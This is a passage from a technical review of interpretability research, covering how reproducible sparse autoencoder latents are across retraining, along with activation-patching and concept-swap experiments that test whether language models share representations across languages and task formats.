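| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The ReLU SAE is the most reproducible, but its reconstruction leaves out the most. Allowing more active latents in a TopK SAE improves reconstruction but makes the latents less stable, much as it made rare latents in GPT-2 less sensitive to paraphrases. More training improves stability only up to a point, since about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

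### What stable and unstable latents respond to

The main experiment used 96 TopK sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that differed only in their random seeds. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but few were close to that average. About half reappeared in almost all the others, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

Stable latents were active on 0.44% of tokens and unstable ones on 0.18%. Their automatically generated descriptions differed more sharply. Among latents with reasonably accurate descriptions, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions for unstable latents and 11.3% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% for unstable latents and 32.0% for stable ones. A typical unstable latent responded to words beginning with "wr", and a typical stable one to "no longer" and similar negations. Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 could distinguish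 stable from unstable latents with 88% accuracy.

This is encouraging for recurrence, because a latent for "wr" would rarely reappear in a translation. Latents that recur across languages may therefore be more reproducible than average, although Gerasimov and colleagues didn't test paraphrases or translations. The stable group still contains many latents for substrings, since they make up 11.3% of it and it is much larger than the unstable group.

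Removing a set of stable latents also worsened reconstruction and next-token prediction more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The fourfold number more than compensates for the difference in how often the two kinds are active.

### Reproducible subspaces

When a latent fails to reappear, the new SAE may have covered the same part of the space with different directions. Suppose a model arranges the days of the week in a circle. One SAE covers the circle's plane with three latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another uses latents at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each latent is 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none match. But both sets span the same plane, and either can reconstruct any point on the circle.

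Gerasimov and colleagues produced this effect in artificial data with 32 dimensions, 80 ordinary directions and 20 more confined to a single plane. Latents for the ordinary directions reappeared in nearly every run, while those for the plane reappeared in about a quarter of runs. The latents for the plane still covered a similar part of the space from run to run.

For GPT-2, the researchers took the main dimensions spanned by one run's unstable latents and measured how much of another run's unstable directions they captured. If $P_A$ projects onto the first run's dimensions and the columns of $D_B$ are the second run's directions, the share is

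$$\frac{\lVert P_A D_B\rVert_F^2}{\lVert D_B\rVert_F^2}.$$

This share was close to the share captured of the first run's own directions. However, the unstable latents span roughly 450 to 500 effective dimensions out of 768, and a random 500-dimensional subspace would capture 65% of any set of directions on average. A second test gives stronger evidence that the unstable directions tend to lie in a particular region. A linear classifier trained to pick out one run's unstable directions did about equally well on another run's. That region is still much too large to represent one concept.

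### Atomic features

Peng and colleagues offer a theory in which the true features are fixed even though retrained autoencoders can find different ones. They start from the linear representation hypothesis and call its features "atomic". They prove that, if the inputs are varied enough, the atomic dictionary is the only efficient one. Any smaller dictionary that describes every activation exactly needs at least twice as many active features for some inputs.

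Real SAEs are probably much smaller than the atomic dictionary, so the more useful result concerns what they find. Let $p_i$ be how often feature $i$ is present, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these frequencies for all but the $m$ most common features. An SAE with $m$ latents that comes close enough to the best possible reconstruction, with the right number active, recovers feature $i$ whenever

$$p_i \geq C\,T(m)$$

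for some constant $C$. Larger SAEs should therefore keep the common features and add rarer ones. This fits the results from language models, where latents that are active more often also tend to be more reproducible.

The researchers tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 512 to 131,072 latents and checked whether each latent had a match in every larger SAE. They also retrained three of the SAEs for Google's Gemini embedding model with a different random seed.

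| Latents in the SAE | Matched after retraining | Matched in every larger SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 (91.8%) | 303 (59.2%) |
| 4,096 | 3,564 (87.0%) | 2,974 (72.6%) |
| 32,768 | 17,856 (54.5%) | 15,881 (48.5%) |

Wider SAEs reproduce a smaller share of their latents but a much larger number, so a falling percentage is compatible with finding more real features. In the other embedding model, 69.4% of the latents in the 4,096-latent SAE had a match in every larger one. Persistence also depends on sparsity, and it fell to 58.7% for Gemini and 63.6% for the other model when the researchers retrained the 4,096-latent SAEs with 128 active latents instead of 32.

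Retraining on different data is a harder test than changing the seed. Between 26% and 59% of latents had a match in an SAE trained on a different collection of texts, compared with at most 15% of directions from principal component analysis. This is good evidence that the SAEs find more than patterns specific to one dataset. The theory has not been tested in the same way on the residual stream, where Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAE width had no consistent effect on stability.

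In the first row of the table, nearly 92% of the smallest SAE's latents reappeared after retraining, but only 59% had a counterpart in every larger SAE. High reproducibility at one size can be misleading, because a latent can reappear as a result of a compromise shared by all small SAEs.

### Splitting and absorption

Two of these compromises matter for recurrence. In feature splitting, several specific latents in a larger SAE replace one general latent in a smaller SAE. In feature absorption, the general latent remains but fails to activate on some cases it should cover, so a latent for words starting with "L" may not activate on "lion".

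Peng and colleagues explain both by treating many latents as "molecules", or mixtures of atomic features. If a model has separate directions for pets, dogs and cats, an SAE with only one latent for them will learn mostly the pet direction. With two latents, it does best by learning "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", which leaves no latent that is active for all pets. With three, it can represent each direction separately.

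Something similar happens with words that begin with "a". This table shows how often the best latent for "a" was active on words with four different beginnings:

| Latents in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle SAE, separate latents covered most words beginning with "ab", "ap" and "as", and each latent's direction contained some of the general "a" direction. The drop disappeared when the researchers let the smaller SAEs use as many active latents as the largest ones, so the main cause seems to be too strict a limit on active latents.

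The same process could hide a recurring concept. Suppose a model adds a direction for smallness to a direction for the language, and the smallness, English and French directions are equal in length and at right angles to each other. If an SAE learned one latent for "small plus English" and another for "small plus French", the two languages would share no latent. Their Jaccard overlap would be zero, even though the smallness direction contributed half of each activation's squared length. The two decoder directions would have a cosine similarity of 0.5, so comparing directions within the dictionary could reveal the shared part.

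Absorption probably doesn't explain most of the seed dependence. Paulo and Belrose point out that longer training increases absorption but makes retrained SAEs more alike.

### Features over the course of training

Researchers can also apply the same method to a model at different points in its training. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained separate SAEs at seven points in the training of Pythia 160M and 410M. They matched latents by activation correlation and called a latent persistent if its lineage was stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after the start. They found 51 persistent latents in the 160M model and 49 in the 410M model.

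Of the 51 latents, 37 were already present after 1,000 of 143,000 training steps. By then, they were active on mostly the same tokens as at the end of training, but their decoder directions were still nearly unrelated to their final ones. Matching by direction would have treated most of them as new features. A latent can therefore keep its role while its direction changes, and whether it counts as recurring depends on the matching method.

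Persistence was a poor guide to meaning. Removing all 51 persistent latents raised the smaller model's prediction error by 0.90 nats (the unit of cross-entropy), compared with 0.57 for 49 similarly broad latents that had not persisted, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Almost all of the effect came from 19 latents with unclear or meaningless descriptions, many of them for broken characters and fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean text. Removing the other 32, which had clearer descriptions, had no measurable effect.

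The SAEs in this study were also trained on little data, at most 256,000 activations each, whereas Paulo and Belrose used eight billion tokens. Since every checkpoint had its own SAE, some latents may have seemed to disappear only because the new SAE divided up the activation space differently. Stecher and colleagues repeated the experiment with other seeds, and the number of persistent latents changed by at most 12%, but similar counts don't show that the same latents persisted. Retraining the SAE at a single checkpoint and counting the latents that seem to appear or disappear would show how much of the change comes from the method.

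### Random networks and random dictionaries

A baseline can randomize either the model or the dictionary. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the activations. In many settings, especially for larger models, automatic descriptions predicted the activity of the resulting latents about as well as they did for latents from the trained models. The descriptions' accuracy fell to around chance only in a control that kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random starting vector every time it appeared.

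A random network processes the same token in much the same way each time, so an SAE can find a latent for the word "small" even in an untrained model. Heap and colleagues found that latents in random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those in trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Reproducibility distinguishes trained models from random ones better than descriptions of the latents do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a random GPT-2, most of the stable latents disappeared, even though automatic descriptions could still score highly.

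The best use of a random network in studying recurrence would be to run the whole experiment on it. A random network has learned nothing about meaning, so if its features overlap more between paraphrases than between unrelated sentences, the extra overlap must come from shared tokens and similar form. This overlap should shrink as the paraphrases share fewer words, and nearly vanish for translations into another alphabet. If a trained model has no more overlap than the random one, the result is not evidence of a concept.

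*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) keeps the trained model but freezes either the SAE's encoder or its decoder at random values and trains the rest of the SAE. Replacing the model's activations with these SAEs' reconstructions harmed its predictions only modestly more than using a fully trained SAE. SAEs whose decoder could move only slightly from its random starting directions did about as well as a trained ReLU SAE, and sometimes better. When probes could use five latents to detect a property, the frozen versions were only 3% to 8% behind fully trained SAEs.

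Two SAEs with different frozen random decoders would have almost no directions in common, yet both would do reasonably well on reconstruction and probe accuracy. Good scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that a latent's direction belongs to the model. Recurrence could be weak evidence too. If sentences and their translations also share more latents than unrelated sentences do in such an SAE, this overlap supports a claim about the similarity of the activations, but not about any particular latent.

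### A latent, a group or a subspace

A single latent from a single SAE is the weakest candidate for a model's representation of a concept. It can be a mixture of features, have gaps where a more specific latent fires instead, or fail to reappear when the SAE is retrained. About half of the latents in the GPT-2 experiment reappeared almost every time, and these are much better supported. A researcher who wants to name one latent as the model's concept of smallness should at least show that it reappears this reliably and that it also appears in a wider SAE.

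For most concepts, a small group of latents and the subspace they span are a safer choice than a single latent. A group can include both "small plus English" and "small plus French", and its span stays the same when another run divides the same plane differently. Direct evidence for this is still incomplete, because Gerasimov and colleagues measured the subspace of all unstable latents together, not the subspace of a particular concept.

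Testing one concept would take only a few retrained SAEs. The researcher would use half of the texts about smallness to choose perhaps five latents in each SAE, and then measure how much of one run's directions another run's subspace captures. Five random dimensions out of 768 would capture about 0.65%, so chance is easy to exclude. The groups of latents for "big" and "short" would make a better baseline, since a subspace that matches those equally well represents size in general. The researcher could then use the other half of the texts, with their translations, to test whether activations recur within the subspace.

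## Whether the recurring state does the same work in every form

Even if every retrained SAE finds the same subspace for smallness, and the activations for "small" and "petit" both lie in it, later layers could use that part of the activation to answer an English question but not a French one. Measuring overlap can't detect this difference, but activation patching can test for what Harding calls "use" by replacing the state from one form with the state from the other.

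Measuring overlap and swapping states can give conflicting results. A state may recur in two forms but affect the output in only one, or the two forms may depend on different states that have the same effect.

### Designing a swap

The source and target of a swap should be about different concepts. Otherwise, as in the TriForm patching, a successful swap and one with no effect both leave the output unchanged. In the antonym example, the researcher copies the activation at "hot" in an English request to the position of "petit" in a French one. The researcher should write down the predicted answer beforehand, because almost any result can seem reasonable afterward.

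| Answer after the swap | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| "froid" (cold) | The model uses the English state for heat as it would use a French one |
| "grand" (big) | The swap had no effect |
| "cold" | The swap also transferred the output language |
| "chaud" (hot) | The model repeats the inserted concept without finding its opposite |
| An unrelated word | The swap damaged the activation |

Control donors help separate these explanations. Replacing an activation with itself should change nothing. *RouteVerify* (2026) points out that this confirms that the code works but does not show that the location is unimportant. A French donor about heat shows how well the swap works when the form stays the same, and *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) treats such a within-language patch as the ceiling. A random vector of the same size shows how much an arbitrary disturbance would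 change the output. An English donor about a third concept, such as wetness, should produce "sec" (dry) and not "froid".

The wrong-concept donor is especially important. In *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026), which studies how models override a word's usual meaning, taking one activation from the wrong item reduced recovery in all 142 cases. But the wrong donors lowered the competing answer's score at least as much as the right ones did. Someone who measured only that drop would have counted these failures as successes.

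The interventions being compared also have to cover the same range of values. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) compared patching sites individually with patching them jointly and found one kind of apparent difference in 105 of 185 cases. Using the same range for both reduced the count to nine.

Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, fixed the predictions, controls and rules for success in advance. Qwen2.5 7B had to give the next, previous or mirror-image item in three sequences: the numbers 0 to 15, the letters "a" to "p", and binary strings. Shan took the activation for "previous" at one number, subtracted the activation for "next" at the same number, and added the difference to the activation for "next" at a letter. Shan matched the number 3 with the letter "i", so the answer should have changed from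 "j" to "h".

Of 36 combinations of wording, sequences and operations, only the change from "next" to "previous" between numbers and letters passed in two separate rounds. Its effect was larger than that of a difference for the wrong operation, and larger than the average effect of 32 random directions of equal length. Having only one combination pass both rounds is weaker evidence against shared operations than it seems, because the model did well enough on the basic tasks for only 12 combinations to qualify in the first round and six in the second.

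### Swapping concepts between translation prompts

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, ran swaps of this kind on Llama 2 7B. Each prompt gave five example translations and then a new word. In one pair, the source prompt asked for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and the target prompt asked for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". The researchers copied the activation at the last token of the source prompt into the target prompt, one layer at a time. Over 200 such pairs, the result depended on the layer:

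| Layers | Typical answer | Concept from | Output language from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | "柠檬" (lemon) | Target | Target |
| 12–16 | "limone" (lemon) | Target | Source |
| 17–31 | "libro" (book) | Source | Source |

In the middle range, the swap changed the language but not the concept. By then the last token's activation contains the output language but not yet the concept, which comes later from the word being translated. This order may depend on the task, since Fierro and colleagues found the opposite order when models recalled facts. The language can also be confined to a small part of the activation. In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026), swapping 92 of 4,096 dimensions redirected the output language in about two-thirds of cases, while swapping all the others never did.

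To change the concept but keep the output language, Dumas and colleagues swapped the states at the last token of the word being translated, from a chosen layer onward. When the swap began at any layer from 0 to 15, the model gave the Chinese word for "book". A German word's state from a German-to-Italian prompt therefore worked in place of a French word's state in a French-to-Chinese prompt.

This could happen in two ways. The state might be a sum $z_C + z_\ell$ of a part for the concept and a part for the language. Alternatively, it might be specific to German, and the model might have a separate way to translate German into Chinese. To decide between these explanations, the researchers averaged the state over source prompts with five input languages. If the state is a sum,

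$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i},$$

so the concept part survives at full strength. Language-specific states, they argued, would blend into something the model couldn't use.

Averaging across languages made the correct Chinese word more likely than a single source did. Averaging over different prompts in the same two languages did not improve on a single source, so the gain came from varying the languages. The same improvement appeared in several other models, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B.

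The averaging test is less decisive than it looks, because averaging five language-specific vectors at right angles to one another doesn't cancel them out. Each remains at a fifth of its strength, so five separate translation routes could all contribute to producing the same Chinese word. Chinese was also one of the five input languages, so part of the average came from the word the model was supposed to produce.

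Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, avoided the last problem by leaving English and both languages of the target prompt out of the average. They tested 256 pairs of nouns at 26 points in the training of EuroLLM 1.7B. From early in training, for most language pairs, inserting an averaged concept gave translations about as accurate as the model's ordinary ones or more accurate.

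A manual check showed that some of the gains were not improvements in translation ability. French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado", and averaging changed the answer from "avocado" to the expected "attorney". Averaging also stopped the model from copying French "tour" instead of translating it as "tower". These cases are still consistent with a shared state, because averaging across languages would mostly remove a meaning that only the French word has. But they weaken the claim that an averaged concept is better than one from a single language.

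Dumas and colleagues also inserted averaged states into prompts that asked for a definition. The resulting definitions were about as close to dictionary definitions as those the model gave when it saw the word itself. States from translation prompts worked about as well as states from definition prompts. The same state can therefore be used for two tasks, at least for easily pictured nouns such as "ant". They did not test concepts tied to one language, such as German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

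### Swapping the latents that two languages share

In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang studied whole solutions to grade-school math problems rather than single words. Five models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters attempted each problem in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. For each model, they kept only the problems it solved in all six languages, which left 60 for Llama and 202 for the larger Qwen model. This makes the solutions comparable, but probably favors problems on which the model works similarly in every language.

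They trained TopK SAEs with 128 active latents, then made each swap as follows:

1. Encode one activation from a solution in the target language and one from a solution to the same problem in another language, the donor.
2. Find the set $S$ of latents active in both.
3. Replace the target's value for each latent in $S$ with the donor's value.
4. Decode the result and add back whatever part of the target activation the SAE had failed to reconstruct.
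5. Run the remaining layers and measure the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without the swap.

Because the decoder is linear, the new activation is

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_{\text{target}} + \sum_{j \in S}\left(z_j^{\text{donor}} - z_j^{\text{target}}\right)d_j.$$

The swap changes how strongly the shared latents activate but does not add latents that are active only in the donor. Bogdanov and Huang divided the divergence by the number of shared latents and called the latents more interchangeable when the result was lower.

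They also trained a contrastive SAE at each layer, which is rewarded for giving similar latents to activations from the same problem. Its extra loss is the average over activations $i$ of

$$-\log\frac{\sum_{j \in P_i} e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{s_{ik}}},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of two sets of latent values divided by 0.1, and $P_i$ contains the other activations from the same problem in any language. The table compares the two SAEs. The last column counts the layers where the contrastive SAE had the lower divergence per shared latent.

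| Model | Latents shared, ordinary SAE | Latents shared, contrastive SAE | Average change in CKA | Layers more interchangeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 11–62% | 16–67% | +0.19 | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 13–51% | 24–69% | +0.23 | 14 of 14 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4–6% | 1–17% | +0.57 | 7 of 17 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87–96% | 85–94% | +0.33 | 0 of 16 |
| Phi-3 mini | 1–17% | 9–39% | +0.24 | 7 of 20 |

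Two random sets would share 1.0% to 1.6% of their latents, depending on the size of the dictionary. Gemma's overlap is 87% to 96%, but it shares about 90% of its latents even between different problems, so most of them can't be specific to the problem. Swapping their values changed the most likely next token in 18% to 63% of cases, depending on the layer, so latents that recur almost everywhere can still have values that don't suit another language.

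Geometric similarity is a poor substitute for swapping latents to test whether they are interchangeable. The contrastive SAE raised CKA at nearly every layer but made the latents more interchangeable at only half of them. At the layers with the most sharing, all but one of them in Gemma, the average unnormalized divergence more than doubled, from 1.58 to 3.52.

Dividing by the number of latents can also make a worse result look better. At layers with less than 15% sharing, the contrastive SAE raised the average divergence from 0.20 to 0.30, but it doubled the number of shared latents, so the divergence per latent fell slightly. Some of the apparent gains in Llama and Phi may come from this division. When the researchers retested with normalized activations, three of the four Llama and Phi layers gave the opposite result, while the gains persisted at both Qwen layers.

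Since the donor is a solution to the same problem, nothing should change in this test either. Bogdanov and Huang therefore added donors from different problems and donors with shuffled values, which were more disruptive than same-problem donors in 25 of 28 comparisons. The difference was sometimes modest. For example, at the layer they tested in Qwen3 4B, the ordinary SAE's divergence per latent was 0.0088 for the same problem and 0.0114 for a different one. The shared latents may carry some information about the problem and a good deal about the stage the solution has reached. That would fit the earlier finding that many of them respond to punctuation before an answer.

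### One state in several tasks

A concept such as France should be usable for more than one purpose. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, tested this mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers gave each word in the model's vocabulary a direction at each layer, based on how a small change in the activation there affects what the model says now or later. They averaged this effect over 1,000 texts:

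$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t.$$

The directions are the rows of $UJ_\ell$, where $U$ is the matrix that the logit lens uses on its own.

The researchers then swapped the France direction for the China direction in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the same swap produced the right answer for China in each case. In a larger test with 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the answer expected after the swap became the most likely one in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swap worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present along its direction, so the model may have used some other state for those concepts.

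This is good evidence that one state can serve the same function in several tasks, although most of the swaps failed at normal strength. The directions also affect answers in another language in at least one case. When the model had to give the opposite of "小" (small) in Chinese, swapping the directions for the English words "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed its answer from "大" (big) to "长" (long), much like the earlier antonym swaps.

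The same paper contains a clear example of recurrence without common use. The model read a Spanish passage and then did one of four tasks. The direction for "Spanish" was active at similar rates in all of them, but swapping it for "French" affected only two:

| Task | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | "Spanish" became "French" |
| Name a famous author in that language | "García Márquez" became "Victor Hugo" |
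| Continue the passage | The model still wrote Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language | The model still noticed an inserted French sentence |

The pattern was similar for eight passages. However, the researchers made the swap only at the tokens of the question, so the model could have continued in Spanish by using activations from the passage itself. The result shows that the model does not need the state at the question to continue the text, but the same direction may still matter elsewhere.

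Overall similarity can be misleading, because two activations could be very similar overall but differ in the part that determines the answer. In another experiment, the researchers extracted a vector for each concept from prompts such as "Tell me about" followed by the concept's name, then split each vector into a combination of 16 word directions and a remainder. The word directions accounted for only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. When the model had to think of an item in a category and name it, swapping the word-direction part put the new item among the five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remainder was swapped. The word directions have an advantage here because the researchers chose them for their effect on words. In a test of two-step factual reasoning, the gap was smaller (61% versus 28%).

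### Different states that do the same work

States that differ between forms can also have the same use, most clearly in tasks such as finding an antonym. Each layer's attention has several heads, which move information separately. A function vector is the sum of the outputs of the few heads that do most to make a model perform a task. Adding this vector to the residual stream can make the model perform that task in another prompt.

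Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, asked whether the heads with the most influence are also the ones whose outputs stay most similar when the format changes. They used seven relations, such as antonym and cause and effect, each in open-ended English prompts, open-ended French or Spanish prompts, and multiple-choice prompts. They tested two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, and ranked every head in two ways:

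- **Influence:** They scrambled the examples in a prompt, for instance by pairing "house" with "cold", and measured how much restoring one head's normal activation raised the probability of the right answer.
- **Invariance:** They used RSA to measure how well a head's outputs grouped prompts by relation, whatever the format.

In every model, the five most influential heads and the five most invariant heads had none in common. The top 20 lists shared between zero and four heads. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025), a forerunner of this study, found that activation patching did not identify the invariant heads even when the prompts were more varied.

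The most invariant states were mostly not the most causal ones, but the two properties are related. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of 100 would share about ten. Its lists of the 100 most invariant and 100 most causal heads shared 28. The other three models also had roughly three times the overlap expected by chance, or more.

Opiełka and colleagues call the sum of the most invariant heads' outputs a concept vector. They added both kinds of vector to prompts that mixed examples of antonyms and of translation into French. The table shows the largest change in probability after the word "salty" in Llama 3.1 70B.

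| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open-ended French | "su", the start of a French word, +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vector also transferred the format of the prompts it came from, while the concept vector promoted "sweet" each time. Concept vectors from English prompts could also make the model give Spanish antonyms when the rest of the prompt was in Spanish. But they did little when the prompt contained no examples of the task, so they seem able to strengthen a task the prompt has already introduced but not to start one.

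For the same relation, function vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly orthogonal. But copying an attention head's activation from multiple-choice prompts into scrambled open-ended English prompts raised the probability of the right answer by up to 0.23, while the effect in the other direction was at most 0.02. Very different states can therefore have some of the same effects, though replacing one with the other may work in only one direction.

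Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, found that a similar kind of vector transfers well between wordings. The experiments covered 12 tasks in six models, with eight wordings per task, such as "The opposite of {X} is" and "antonym({X}) =". For the strongest tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell by less than ten percentage points when the vector came from a different wording. This is compatible with the results of Opiełka and colleagues, because none of Nadaf's wordings changed the answer from a word to the letter of an option. Once Nadaf accounted for the task, the cosine similarity of two vectors barely improved predictions of how well they would transfer. Low similarity between vectors from two wordings is therefore weak evidence that the model treats the wordings differently.

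Models rely on partly different attention heads when a task is given through examples rather than instructions. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) built function vectors from example pairs such as "Japan, Tokyo" and from instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". Both kinds improved performance on the tasks, but in the main Llama models they shared only four to seven of their 20 most influential heads. Adding both vectors usually helped more than adding one. Part of that benefit may come from a stronger intervention, since adding the same vector twice sometimes worked about as well.

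A swap can fail because two forms store a concept along different directions, even if they arrange their concepts in the same way. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* includes a test for this between models trained separately on different languages. The researchers rotate the source model's activation to fit the target model before inserting it, and compare the result with those from an unrotated activation and a random one. Within one model, a researcher could estimate the rotation from some concepts and test it on others. If only the rotated state worked, the two forms would have matching arrangements but different states, as in the earlier example where "petit" had the same activation as "hot". This would not show that the model itself converts between the forms, because the researcher would have supplied the rotation.
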